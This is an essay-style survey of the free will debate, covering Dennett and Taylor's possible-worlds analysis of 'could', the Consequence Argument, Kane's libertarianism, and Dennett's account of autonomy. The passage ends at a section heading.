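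Taylor and Dennett began with very simple worlds that the American philosopher W. V. Quine had described, which consist only of matter and empty space. A function *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*) has the value 1 if there is matter at the place (*x*, *y*, *z*) at time *t*, and 0 if there is not. Any such function is a possible world. Stars, golfers and putters are connected regions of filled points that last for some time. Taylor and Dennett knew that modern physics is far more complicated, but they thought these worlds were good enough for getting clear about possibility.

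On their account, "possible" means that something happens in at least one of a set of worlds they called X, and "necessary" means that it happens in every world in X. For example, Socrates might have had red hair if some world in X contains a red-haired man who is otherwise so like Socrates that we would count him as the same person. We have to work out which worlds belong in X from what the speaker means, because logic does not determine this.

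Taylor and Dennett show how much this matters with an example from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were." He did not mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try, or if something else had been different.

On the narrow method, which follows Austin's wording literally, X contains only worlds that have our laws of nature and exactly match ours just before the putt. If determinism is true, there is only one such world, and he misses in it, so he could not have holed the putt. The broad method also includes worlds that differ slightly from ours, such as ones where Austin grips the club a little more firmly. In some of these he holes the putt, so he could have holed it, even if every one of these worlds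 is deterministic.

However, X must not be too broad. If Austin is hopeless at golf, people will rightly deny that he could have holed the putt. But if X included worlds in which he took years of lessons and became a champion, it would follow that he could have holed it.

Taylor and Dennett thought that Austin himself needed the broad method, because he went on to say that "further experiments" might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt. A blog post about their paper, also called *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), explains why this remark mattered to them. Suppose Austin tries ten more putts from the same distance and holes nine. Each attempt takes place in slightly different conditions, so on the narrow method none of them is relevant to the putt he missed, even though they are obviously the right way to find out what he can do.

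Dennett made the same point about a steamship traveling at 20 knots. We may truly say that it can do 25, but on the narrow method, a ship in a deterministic world can do only the speed it is doing. He and Taylor also compared two deterministic chess programs to show that one can have abilities the other lacks. Dennett claimed that nobody who seriously investigates what is possible considers only exactly identical circumstances, and he challenged incompatibilists to explain why anyone should.

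None of this depends on Dennett's theory of consciousness. Someone who believes in qualia could add them to the description of each world and still use the broad method.

### Is similarity enough?

The broad method fits most everyday talk about what people and machines can do. But incompatibilists can reply that it doesn't show whether the woman could have stayed, given her past exactly as it was. Likewise, Austin's ten putts show only the undisputed fact that he is good at short putts.

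The method also needs a rule about which small differences to allow. Suppose a prisoner is chained to a wall. In some world much like ours, one link of the chain is slightly weaker and breaks when he pulls. We would not conclude that he could have left. To get the right answer, we have to hold the chain fixed and vary other things, such as what the prisoner wants or how hard he pulls. Taylor and Dennett admitted that their idea of similarity was vague and thought this unavoidable. Incompatibilists think that we must also hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, so an appeal to similarity alone does not refute them.

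Steward instead objects that Taylor and Dennett misunderstood the word "could." Suppose a duck quacked just as Austin was putting. If he holes the putt in every similar world where the duck is quiet, he *would* have holed it without the quack. If he holes it in most of them, he *very likely would* have, and if he holes it in some, he *might* have. But none of these is what we mean when we say he *could* have holed it. Even someone with no skill might hole a putt by luck. And if the quack gave Austin the idea of putting, he probably would not have holed it without the quack, although he could have.

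Asking whether Austin *could* have holed the putt in the other worlds doesn't help, because we would have to look at still more worlds to answer that, and so on forever.

Steward thinks that "Austin could have holed it" is about the actual world. It means that he had an ability that made success likely. We judge whether he had it from how well he plays, his form that day, the length of the putt and the wind. Similarly, a driver who regrets turning right may say that she could have turned left because she remembers that there was no barrier, no sign forbidding it and nobody holding a gun to her head. She doesn't have to think about any other world. Steward therefore thinks that Austin could have holed the putt in conditions exactly as they were. In her view, we get the opposite answer only by asking whether he would have holed it if everything had been just as it was, which is not a sensible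 question because everything *was* just as it was.

Steward is right that one success in a similar world is not enough for an ability. A beginner has no real ability to hole putts, but there is surely a world close to ours in which he gets lucky. Taylor and Dennett could improve their account by saying that Austin has the ability if he succeeds in most of the similar worlds in which he tries. This also deals with the duck, since worlds in which Austin never attempts the putt don't count. It avoids the endless series too, because it depends only on what happens in the worlds in which he tries. Steward accepts that somebody might explain abilities this way, although she thinks that English speakers talk about them as features of the actual world.

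Steward thinks determinism, as Dennett defines it, conflicts with our everyday belief that things could have gone differently, and that this is a reason to doubt determinism. But her account seems to help compatibilists more than she allows. A deterministic world could contain a good golfer who is on form and facing a short putt in a light wind. If that is all it takes for Austin to have been able to hole the putt, determinism does not rule it out. To avoid this conclusion, Steward needs to show that when the past and the laws guarantee a miss, he lacks the ability or the ability is not enough. Nothing in her explanation of the word "could" shows this. She also admits that she has said little about opportunities, such as the driver's chance to turn left, and the woman's question is more like the driver's than like Austin's.

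### What caused Kennedy's death?

Taylor and Dennett also wanted to answer the fear that in a deterministic world nobody deserves credit or blame for causing anything, because conditions at the birth of the universe settled everything. They thought this fear comes from confusing two relations between causes and effects.

Suppose Betty trips Arthur and he falls. Let X be a set of possible worlds much like ours, including some in which she trips him, some in which she doesn't, some in which he falls and some in which he stays on his feet. Her tripping him is causally sufficient for his fall if he falls in every world in X in which she trips him. It is causally necessary if she trips him in every world in X in which he falls, which means he would not have fallen if she hadn't tripped him. If Arthur was drunk and about to fall anyway, Betty's tripping him was sufficient for his fall but not necessary.

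Determinism implies that the complete state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for President Kennedy's death in November 1963. But that state was not necessary, because there are possible worlds where an atom in a distant galaxy started in a slightly different place and Lee Harvey Oswald still shoots Kennedy. Taylor and Dennett thought that when we ask what caused something, we are mainly interested in what was necessary for it. So "Oswald pulled the trigger" is a much better answer than a complete description of the early universe. Likewise, the early universe may have been sufficient for the woman to go abroad, but we learn why she went by finding out, for example, that she would have stayed if the work had been dull.

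This answers the idea that people in a deterministic world are only channels through which the Big Bang acts. But being necessary for an event isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. Oswald's birth was also necessary for the shooting as it happened, and nobody holds his mother responsible. Some general facts about the early universe were necessary too, such as that it contained enough matter to form stars.

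*Causes and Cans* quotes an example from *Freedom Evolves* which shows that someone can be to blame even though his act was not necessary. Everybody at a French Foreign Legion outpost wants Fred dead. The night before Fred crosses the desert, Tom poisons the water in his canteen. Dick, who doesn't know this, replaces the water with sand. Then Harry pokes holes in the canteen so that what he thinks is water will run out. Fred dies of thirst. If Dick had done nothing, the water would have leaked out through Harry's holes, and if Harry had done nothing, Fred would have had a canteen full of sand. So neither man's act was necessary for Fred's death, but we would hardly excuse them both. Fred would have lived if none of the three had acted, but this does not tell us how to divide the blame.

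The distinction between necessity and sufficiency also has little effect on the Consequence Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* points out that determinism is a claim about what the laws and the state of the world entail, not about what causes what. Van Inwagen can therefore agree that the Big Bang did not cause the woman's decision in any sense that matters for blame. He needs only the premise that the Big Bang and the laws together left her no alternative.

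### Can anyone have power over the past?

Taylor and Dennett offer a direct refutation of the Consequence Argument in a short appendix. Their version of the argument relies on the rule that if you have the power to cause one event, and that event can't happen without a second, then you also have the power to cause the second. If determinism is true, the woman could not have stayed unless the distant past or the laws of nature had been different. So if she had the power to stay, the rule implies that she had the power to change one of them, which is absurd.

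The rule fails on Taylor and Dennett's own account of causation. They thought that you have the power to cause an event only if there is some group of similar worlds where the event happens in at least one and never happens without a certain action of yours. A potter, for example, can make a vase that would not exist without her work. The vase could not exist without matter, but she does not have the power to cause matter to exist, since there would be matter whether or not she worked. Taylor and Dennett thought students learn to avoid this mistake in their first logic course.

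Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replied that modern versions of the argument don't use this rule. They use a weaker one about what would be true if people used the powers they have. The potter can do something such that, if she did it, there would be matter. This is true, and it doesn't imply that she creates matter. With rules of this kind, Gustafsson rebuilt the argument in roughly these steps:

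1. Suppose the woman could have done something such that, if she had done it, she would have stayed.
2. If determinism is true, then if she had done it, either the distant past or the laws would have been different.
3. Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the distant past might have been different.
4. So if she had done it, the laws would have been different.
5. Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws would have been different.
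6. So she could not have stayed.

This reply is good because Taylor and Dennett's objection doesn't apply to the new argument. A compatibilist therefore has to reject its third or fifth step.

The American philosopher David Lewis rejected the fifth. He agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but he thought that a person in a deterministic world may be able to do something even though, if she had done it, a law would already have been broken. If the woman had stayed, some tiny event in her brain shortly before would have violated the actual laws, but her staying would not have caused the violation.

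Taylor and Dennett rejected the third step. They posted their reply on Dennett's website, explaining in *Lovers of the Consequence argument* that the journal *Analysis* would not consider it because their authorship could not reasonably be hidden. In *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, Gustafsson (2023) reports their argument that if someone had acted otherwise, the past would have been different. He found this fairly convincing, at least for the moments just before the act, but denied that it shows anyone was *able* to act otherwise.

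The woman's case makes both points easier to see. Suppose she would have stayed only if her father had been seriously ill. Then if she had stayed, he would already have been ill. This isn't mysterious, because her staying would not have made him ill. But it doesn't show that she could have stayed when he was in fact well.

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett also compared the Consequence Argument to a joke proof that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. The proof fails because mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals. Dennett thought that choices likewise become "up to me" gradually. My choice today is up to me because it came from earlier choices that were up to me, and so on back to a childhood in which very little was. Gustafsson answers that the Consequence Argument goes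 directly from the distant past and the laws of nature to today's choice, without a chain of small steps. Dennett's comparison works better against the argument that I can be responsible for a choice only if I am also responsible for its causes, for their causes, and so on without end.

### Must we add to the actual past?

According to *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* (Ackermans, 2017), Fischer turned his picture of paths branching from a single past into the principle that you have the power to do something only if your doing it could be a continuation of the actual past under the actual laws. If determinism is true, only what you actually do meets this condition, so you never have the power to do anything else. This version of the argument does not use the concept of causation or any rule for transferring powers.

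Before offering it, Fischer had tried to save the version of the argument that Taylor and Dennett attacked. He granted that this version fails if causing something means doing what was necessary for it, and suggested using sufficiency instead. Ackermans points out that, oddly, if the sun is going to shine at noon whatever you do, then almost anything you do this morning is "sufficient" for the sunshine. Fischer admitted that sufficiency was not the ordinary idea of causing something, but thought the argument could still use it.

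Dennett rejected the principle about continuing the actual past. He called taking the past as given "down to the last electron" an "unmotivated insistence," and thought incompatibilists had to justify it. In his abstract for *Natural Freedom*, he wrote that he and Taylor had chosen to sidestep the argument rather than dispose of it.

Fischer does give some motivation for the narrow sense of possibility. He agrees that scientists usually ask what is possible in a broad sense, but he thinks they do so because nobody knows the whole past in detail and because it suits their practical aims. In his view, this doesn't show that the narrow sense is unimportant for freedom. He also finds the alternatives very strange, because we would have to imagine that each path open to us comes with its own past, or that the laws of nature depend on what we do. He adds that the worry is very old, since a version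 of the argument goes back to the early Christian theologian Origen.

Ackermans tries to defend Dennett by changing what we hold fixed. When we decide what to do, we know only a little about the past, and many possible worlds fit what we know. If "the past" means the past as we know it, the woman can see going and staying as two continuations of the same past, even if determinism is true.

This describes deliberation well. No one rules out an option because of the position of an electron she doesn't know about. But what a person can do doesn't depend only on what she knows. A man who doesn't know the door is locked may consider leaving, and leaving is consistent with everything he knows, but he can't leave. So Ackermans's principle explains why a deterministic world can seem open to the people in it, but it doesn't show that the world is open.

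Dennett therefore has not shown that the narrow question is empty. The woman can ask it, and if determinism is true, the answer is that she could not have stayed. But Fischer has not shown, and does not believe, that she is responsible for going only if she could have stayed.

### "I can do no other"

Dennett had already argued for a similar view in a 1984 article, "I Could Not Have Done Otherwise: So What?" He attacked the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. If this principle is false, the Consequence Argument could be sound and people might still be responsible for what they do.

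Dennett's main example was Martin Luther. In 1521, when the authorities demanded that Luther take back his criticisms of the Church, he is supposed to have answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He meant that his conscience made it impossible for him to recant. He may have been exaggerating, but he was not making an excuse, and nobody who believes him thinks he deserves less credit or blame for his stand. Dennett took this as evidence that we don't excuse people just because they could not have done otherwise.

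Dennett also used himself as an example, saying he hoped and believed that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars. He would refuse because he could see how wrong it was, not because he lacked the strength or would not understand the offer. In a very different situation, such as one where the fate of the world depended on it, he might act differently. This kind of inability seems to be part of being a decent person.

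Dennett also argued that we could never test whether a person would have acted differently in exactly the same state, because her brain is never in the same state twice. If responsibility depended on this, we could never tell who was responsible. He thought that when we ask whether someone who has done something terrible could have done otherwise, we usually want to know what the act reveals about the person and whether they will do it again, which a perfect replay of one moment would not tell us.

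The argument about evidence is weaker than the examples. Perhaps we can't tell who is responsible, which is roughly what some skeptics believe. Dennett can conclude at most that we praise and blame people without waiting for the result of such a test.

Van Inwagen can accept what Luther said and still reject Dennett's conclusion. *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes his principle that a person is responsible for a fact only if she was *once* able to act so that it would not have been a fact. Luther may have been unable to recant in 1521, but years earlier he might have been able to study something else or ignore his doubts about the Church. If so, he could be responsible for his stand much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he can no longer prevent. In a 1989 essay, van Inwagen argued that cases like Luther's are common, because it is usually clear to people what they want or ought to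 do, and they can then seldom do anything else. He also argued that they may still be responsible because of earlier choices.

If determinism is true, however, Luther could not have done otherwise at any earlier time. His case therefore can't show that someone who was *never* able to do otherwise could be responsible, which a compatibilist who accepts the Consequence Argument needs to show.

Dennett's example of refusing to torture is harder for van Inwagen to explain. Suppose kind parents raised a man so well that he could never have tortured anyone for money or become someone who would. Few of us would look for a moment when he could have chosen to become cruel before giving him credit for refusing. But if cruel parents raised another man so badly that he could never have become kind, many people would hesitate to blame him for his cruelty. So Dennett's examples make a better case for praising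 people who could not have done otherwise than for blaming them.

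## Would real chance make an agent freer?

If freedom requires that the woman with two job offers could have stayed, given exactly the same past, then she was free only if determinism is false. Libertarians think it is false, and quantum physics may well support this view. But an event that nothing determines seems to happen by chance. It isn't obvious how chance in her brain would give her more control over what she does, and Dennett thought it would give her nothing worth wanting.

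### Two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett argued for this with a chess tournament inside a computer. Two programs, A and B, play each other repeatedly. If they calculated the same way every time, they would repeat one game forever, and we would learn very little about which is better. So the programs use a random number generator to vary the games, for example by choosing between moves that look equally good.

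The generator follows a fixed rule. A very simple one might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. Programmers use much better rules, but those are deterministic too, so programmers call the results pseudo-random. If you restarted the computer with the same starting number, the same varied series of games would follow.

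Suppose B loses the twelfth game, and we notice afterwards that it would have survived by castling, a move that usually brings the king to safety. Could B have castled? Suppose also that B has no time to examine every move, and examines castling only when the generator gives it 8 or more. This time it got a 6. B will not castle however often we replay the game with that 6. But on the broad method, we also look at what B does in similar positions with other numbers. If it often castles in them, it could have castled here and was unlucky. If B's programmer forgot to include castling, B could not have castled with any number.

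Computational Complexity (2005) discusses a simpler reading by the computer scientist David McAllester, in which "the computer could move there" means only that the move is legal. This is a valid use of "could," but it implies that B could have castled even if its program had no way to do it, so a programmer who wants to improve B needs the other reading.

Now suppose A wins nearly all of a thousand games. To understand why, B's programmer needs to find out what A does better. Perhaps it searches further ahead, or detects threats to its king sooner. Determinism doesn't explain A's wins, because B is deterministic too. The difference in ability is real, and she can use it to predict who will win tomorrow's games, but she could not discover it by replaying one game. Dennett said the same about people in his reply to Harris, which Miessler quotes in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*: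 "you can't assess any ability by 'replaying the tape.'"

Taylor and Dennett then considered having the computer take its numbers from a truly random source, the pulses of a Geiger counter detecting radioactive decay. On the standard interpretation of quantum physics, nothing determines exactly when an atom decays. B might now castle or not castle in exactly the same circumstances, so it could have castled even on the narrow method. Yet it plays no better, because it examines the same kinds of move about as often, and A still beats it. Nobody could tell from the games which source the programs were using. Suppes, in *Causality and Computation*, likewise concluded that it makes no difference to computation whether physical causes are deterministic or probabilistic.

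An incompatibilist can accept all this. She thinks free will requires indeterminism along with much else that chess programs lack, so she doesn't think a Geiger counter would make a chess program a free agent. The tournament shows that real chance adds nothing to a player's skill, but it can't show whether responsibility requires real chance, because a chess program isn't responsible for its moves in either case.

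### Opponents who can predict you

The difference between real and pseudo-random numbers sometimes matters to a player. Brodwall (2009), in *From computer determinism to real world indeterminism*, retells the story of an online poker site that published its shuffling method to show that it was fair. With the method and a clock, a cheat could narrow the possible random sequences to about 10,000. From the first few cards he saw, he could then work out which sequence it was, and so which cards everyone else held.

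A pseudo-random sequence always has a pattern by Dennett's own test, because the rule that generates it is much shorter than a list of the numbers. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* makes a similar point, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. So a player who relies on such a sequence is safe only if her opponents cannot find the rule and the starting number in time.

Dennett accepted that real chance is safer than pseudo-randomness for encrypting secret messages. *How Life is Like a Game of Rock-Paper-Scissors* also says that if you were playing against God, you should want quantum indeterminacy, because then even God could not know your next move. Against ordinary opponents, pseudo-random choices are good enough. This seems right, and it limits the claim that nobody could use the difference between the two. However, a poker player whose opponent can predict the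 shuffle has lost a secret, but she still chooses her bets as freely as before, only with worse results.

### Chance first, reasons afterwards

Long before the chess programs, Dennett had looked for a place in human decisions where chance might be useful. *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) begins with the common argument against libertarians that every event is either determined or random, and that nobody is responsible for something that merely happened at random. The British philosopher David Wiggins had replied that "random" can mean either "uncaused" or "pointless," so an undetermined act might still make sense in light of the agent's reasons.

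Dennett agreed, and imagined an experiment to show how this could happen. A person answers ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim, and earns a reward for getting them right. Once a minute, a radioactive source determines whether she answers with buttons or foot pedals. A physicist who knew everything about her could not predict whether her finger or her foot would move next, but anyone who had seen the questions could predict that she would answer that fish swim.

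Dennett called this a "cheap trick," since the chance comes from a machine outside her and has no effect on anything she cares about. Moving the chance inside her does not help much. Chance may determine which of several hundred identical cans of soup a shopper takes, but a libertarian wouldn't be comforted to learn that a man's decision to murder his neighbor was determined while the path of the blow was not.

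Chance at the end of a decision would be worse. If the woman has weighed everything and concluded that she should go abroad, a coin toss in her brain that might make her stay would only get in her way. So Dennett put the chance earlier, while she is still thinking of things to consider. In the first stage of his model, chance partly determines which considerations occur to her. In the second, she dismisses those that seem irrelevant, weighs the rest and acts on the result.

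Dennett's example is Jones, who is finishing a dissertation on Aristotle and has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. She thinks of six considerations, including the salaries, the students and the teaching load, and accepts Swarthmore because of them. Just after she telephones, she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether the seventh would occur to her in time, even someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could not have predicted her choice, though she would have had good reasons for either job.

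Dennett thought the model had several advantages that have little to do with determinism. People have to make even important decisions quickly, so a partly random search may work better than trying to consider everything. The model also allows moral education to make a difference, because a good upbringing can make some considerations more likely to occur to a person without fixing what she will decide.

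Dennett thought the model's most important advantage was that it helps to explain why our decisions seem to be our own work. Many compatibilists picture deciding as a pair of scales, weighted by nature and upbringing, with the agent going whichever way they tip. Dennett compared this with long division, where you can take some credit for a correct answer but have not invented anything. Making a decision can be more like finding a proof in geometry, which feels like your own achievement even if thousands of schoolchildren have found the same one. He quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who said that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. Jones also decided when to stop thinking, knowing that something else might occur to her later, and accepted responsibility for the choice anyway.

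### Does the first stage need real chance?

Dennett pointed out that the model he offered libertarians works equally well without indeterminism. The considerations have to turn up without any obvious pattern, but they can still have causes. Perhaps the seventh consideration came to Jones too late because of what she had eaten for breakfast. She would still have searched for considerations, weighed them and decided when to stop. Dennett doubted that even a complete account of how neurons produce deliberation would reveal whether the process was deterministic.

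So he offered the model to show that indeterminism would not make our actions senseless, not because he thought freedom required it. He also concluded from it that two fellow compatibilists, A. J. Ayer and R. E. Hobart, were wrong to argue that free will requires determinism.

In 1978, Dennett was less dismissive of the libertarians' worry than he later became. He ended the essay by admitting that the idea of a single, unbranching history can cause terror or despair, and that perhaps only denying determinism would relieve it. In *Elbow Room*, he tried to make the idea less frightening by comparing a deterministic world to a lottery in which all the draws were made at the beginning of time. A lottery is just as fair if the organizers draw the winning number before they sell the tickets, as long as nobody knows it. This is a good answer to the complaint that determinism is unfair. It does less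 for someone who wants the outcome to be up to her, since a ticket buyer doesn't control the draw whenever it takes place.

Bob Doyle, who runs the website Information Philosopher, admires the two-stage model but thinks it needs quantum chance. The site's *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism* argues that only real chance can break the chain of causes that leads back to the early universe or produce ideas that were not already implicit in the past. Doyle also asks why evolution would have built a pseudo-random generator into our brains when quantum randomness was already available.

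This may be a good point about how brains work, and Dennett did not deny quantum chance. But he had written in *Elbow Room* that natural selection needs only "an unpatterned generator of raw material, not an uncaused generator." In the same way, Jones needs only a supply of varied ideas. Doyle is right that real chance would mean the early universe did not settle her choice, but it would not give her more control over which ideas occur to her, because she has no more say in a quantum event in her brain than in the state of the early universe.

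### Kane's self-forming actions

The American philosopher Robert Kane gave the most developed libertarian theory of how chance could make an agent freer. According to Information Philosopher's *What If?*, he too had thought of a two-stage model but wanted "something more." In such a model, the agent's character and values determine what she chooses once she has the relevant considerations, so Kane wanted some freedom in the choice itself.

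Kane wanted it because he thought free will requires what he called ultimate responsibility. To have this for an act, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to make her do it. If her character was sufficient to make her go abroad, for example, she must be partly responsible for her character because of choices she made earlier. If her character at the time was sufficient for each of those choices, we have to go back further, and eventually we reach a time before she had made any choices. Kane concluded that some of the choices that formed her character must have had no sufficient cause. He called these self-forming actions. Other free acts can follow from the character she has made for herself, so Kane could agree that Luther was responsible for his stand even if Luther could not have done otherwise at the time.

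In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted. She believes she should stop and help, but she is ambitious and wants to get to the meeting. Kane suggested that a conflict like this stirs up chaotic activity in her brain, which magnifies tiny quantum events until her choice is undetermined. On his account, she is trying to make both choices at once, and each effort interferes with the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Her choice will also make her slightly more or less the kind of person who helps strangers.

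### The luck objection

Imagine two worlds that are exactly alike until the businesswoman chooses. In both, she has the same character and the same reasons, and she makes the same two efforts with the same strength. In one world she stops to help, and in the other she walks on. Nothing about her can explain this difference, because she was the same in both worlds until then. So it seems to be just luck that she helped.

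Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, gave a version of this objection in which God returns the universe a thousand times to the moment before an undetermined choice. If the businesswoman helped in about half of the replays and walked on in the rest, we would surely say that her choice in the next one would be a matter of chance.

Libertarians take the problem seriously. Philosophics' *Flavours of Free Will and Compatibilism* quotes Kane's own statement of it, that quantum jumps "happen merely by chance," so undetermined actions would seem to as well. Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, calls it hopeless to look for free will in a device that amplifies quantum events, because people who care about free will don't want to be generators of random actions. Steward, who is also a libertarian, considers the problem of chance the most powerful objection to views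 like hers. Garnett, in *Freedom and Unpredictability*, argues that her answer is not fully convincing and that another possible defense also fails.

Kane answered that chance does not always remove responsibility. Suppose an angry man brings his arm down on a glass table, trying to break it, and it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he did what he was trying to do. Kane thought that the businesswoman is like this man, except that she is trying to do two things and will succeed whichever she does.

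This works well for the table. It also shows that the objection goes too far if it means that an undetermined act can have no explanation. We can say that the businesswoman stopped because she wanted to help the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* similarly warns against concluding too quickly that chance rules out explanation.

But the man was trying to bring about only one result. The businesswoman was trying to bring about two that could not both happen, and nothing she did settled which one would. Her concern for the victim explains why she helped, but not why she helped *rather than* walked on, since she was just as concerned in the world where she walked on. Kane may have shown that she is responsible for whichever act she performs, but he has not shown that she controls which one it is, the control that determinism seemed to threaten.

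The two-stage model does not get rid of luck. It was luck that the seventh consideration came to Jones a few minutes too late. But it would have been just as much a matter of luck if her breakfast had caused the delay, so the model gives us no reason to prefer either determinism or indeterminism. Luck in a person's upbringing and character is a larger problem, which compatibilists also face.

### Dennett's criticism of Kane

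Dennett criticized Kane's theory at length in *Freedom Evolves*. He thought that responsibility, like mammals, could arise gradually, so it need not begin with any special choices.

Dennett also asked where the chance is supposed to happen. In a review of *Freedom Evolves*, Graham explains that Kane wanted ultimate responsibility to lie somewhere inside the person, and that Dennett replied, "there is no such place." Kane needs the quantum event to be part of the businesswoman's own reasoning. But she would deliberate in just the same way if a Geiger counter in another building sent equally random signals to her brain. This argument gets some of its force from Dennett's theory of consciousness, because it is harder to see why the exact location of the chance event should matter if the self is spread over the whole brain than if there is a central self in which the event could happen.

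Another of Dennett's criticisms does not depend on his theory of consciousness. Suppose two women face the same conflict in the alley. Quantum chance settles it in one woman's brain, and an equally irregular deterministic process settles it in the other's. Neither woman could tell which process was at work in her, and neither could anyone who knew them. On Kane's theory, only the first has performed a self-forming action. If they differ in this way throughout their lives, the first may be ultimately responsible for what she does, but the second never is. Dennett thought it absurd for responsibility to depend on a difference that nobody would ever notice.

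Kane answered this kind of criticism in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He imagined a painter called Alan, who is so discouraged that a rich friend secretly arranges for people to buy his pictures at high prices. Alan believes the buyers admire his work, and he is as happy as he would be if they did. Yet most of us would rather have real admirers, even if we could never tell the difference. Kane thought we also want to be the real source of our choices, not just to feel as if we were.

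He is right that something can matter to us even if we can't detect it. But while Alan clearly lacks people who like his paintings, it is harder to say what the second woman lacks, because she cares about the same things as the first woman, makes the same efforts and has as much control over the result. She lacks only a moment at which her past left both choices open. Dennett's discussion of chess programs won't change the mind of someone who values such a moment for its own sake, but that person can't say the moment would make them better at choosing.

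### Mitchell and the noisy brain

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist and geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, gives indeterminism a different role. In *Free Agents* (2023), he explains how living things evolved into agents for whom things have meaning and value. Delving In's *How Evolution Gave Us Free Will (the Real Thing, Not an Illusion)* (2026) is about the book, and *Do We Have Free Will?* (Rome, 2025) contrasts it with *Determined* by the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who holds that earlier causes determine everything a brain does, "all the way down."

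Mitchell thinks that if the smallest physical details of a brain determined what it did next, the organism's reasons would have no effect on what it did. But he argues that those details don't determine it, because physics is not deterministic and neurons are noisy, so the brain's organization can also affect what happens. Evolution and learning have organized brains so that certain patterns of activity stand for things such as food or danger, and the organism acts on what these patterns mean. Mitchell also thinks that animals can use the noise itself when they need new ideas or need to be unpredictable to predators.

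Compatibilists can accept nearly all of this and deny that reasons need indeterminism to make a difference. The chess programs run on a deterministic computer, yet A wins because of how it is organized. If its programmer removed the part that detects threats to the king, it would start to lose. Similarly, if a mouse runs because it has seen a cat, and would have stayed if it had seen only cheese, then what it saw made a difference, whether or not its neurons are deterministic.

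It is also unclear how the extra room would help. The mouse's reasons are part of the state of its brain. Suppose this whole state, including how the brain is organized, leaves a 60% chance that the mouse will run. Then its reasons have already had their effect by making the chance 60% instead of 10%, and luck decides the rest. If the organization of its brain instead completely settles what the mouse will do, the outcome is as fixed as in a deterministic world. Mitchell can reply that in a deterministic world the particles would cause everything that happens, and the mouse's reasons would only seem to matter. But that is an objection to Dennett's view that patterns such as gliders and desires can really explain what happens, and noise in the brain doesn't help to answer it.

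Mitchell may well be right that brains are noisy. Schurger's model of Libet's experiment assumes that they are, though it would also work with pseudo-random noise. But the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues suggests that chance affects decisions less when people have a clear reason to choose one option over another. Their participants were not torn as Kane's businesswoman is, so the experiment does not refute his theory.

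## What separates a free agent from one that is merely caused or controlled?

If determinism is true, a falling rock, a wasp and the woman with two job offers are all determined. Dennett had to explain why only the woman is free, and he thought the answer lies in what she can do. CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018) includes his abstract for a talk in which he set aside the disputed term "free will" and spoke instead of autonomy, which he described as "a particularly potent variety of self-control."

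### From bacteria to promises

Dennett thought that autonomy comes in degrees and that very simple living things have a little of it. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) included bacteria, oak trees and ants, because they detect things that matter to them and adjust what they do. He thought this doesn't require anything like consciousness, unless we are willing to call automatic elevators conscious. A bacterium can swim away from a poison, but it can't notice that it has avoided harm or consider whether there was a better way to escape.

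An animal that can foresee the results of its actions has more freedom. In his interview with Reason, Dennett explained this using the artificial intelligence theorist Gary Drescher's distinction between two kinds of machine. A situation-action machine has a list of rules, such as "in situation X, do A," and follows whichever rule fits, without representing the reason for it. A choice machine predicts the results of different actions and picks the one whose result it rates highest. Both may be deterministic, but the choice machine can cope with situations that no rule covers. It can also catch some mistakes before acting. For example, a driver who imagines overtaking a truck on a bend can foresee a crash and decide against it, without having to learn from a real one.

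Foresight makes self-control possible, because someone who can predict her own behavior can act in advance to change it. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett (2017) imagined a factory worker who handcuffs herself to levers that pull her hands clear of a metal press. She decided weeks ago to keep her hands out of the machine, and now she doesn't have to think about it. Most self-control is less dramatic. A smoker who knows he always gives in after dinner can stop keeping cigarettes in the house. In his reply to Harris, Dennett admitted that such efforts often fail, but he thought they work often enough to make our freedom partly our own achievement.

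Dennett also compared a bridge player who thoughtlessly plays her ace with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. If determinism is true, neither would have played a different card in exactly the same conditions. But in a slightly different situation the player might have seen that a low card was better, whereas nothing could have led the doll to play one. A person who never sees the point of holding back a high card is somewhere between the two, and Dennett would say that she has less freedom at the bridge table than a good player.

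Language greatly extends these abilities in human beings. We can put a mistake into words, remember the words, and remind ourselves and each other the next time. We can also ask people for their reasons and give them ours, so we can talk someone out of a bad plan before she carries it out. Creatures that often have to answer questions about what they are doing need to keep track of it, which is how Dennett thought selves arose.

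Making a promise requires all these abilities. Suppose the woman promises her father she will come home every Christmas. She has to foresee whether she will be able to, understand that he will rely on her, and turn down a cheap skiing trip in December because of what she said in June.

Evolution gave infants brains that can learn language and self-control, but Dennett told Reason magazine that becoming a moral adult takes learning and doesn't just happen with age. Parents teach a child to think about consequences and to answer for what she has done. Then they have to give up control and tell her, in effect, that she is now her own authority. Some people never become moral adults because of illness or injury, and in other cases it is hard to tell whether someone has. Since children mature gradually, societies have to draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as a minimum age for driving.

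Everything on this list concerns what an agent can do with information, so none of it depends on Dennett's theory of consciousness.

### The digger wasp

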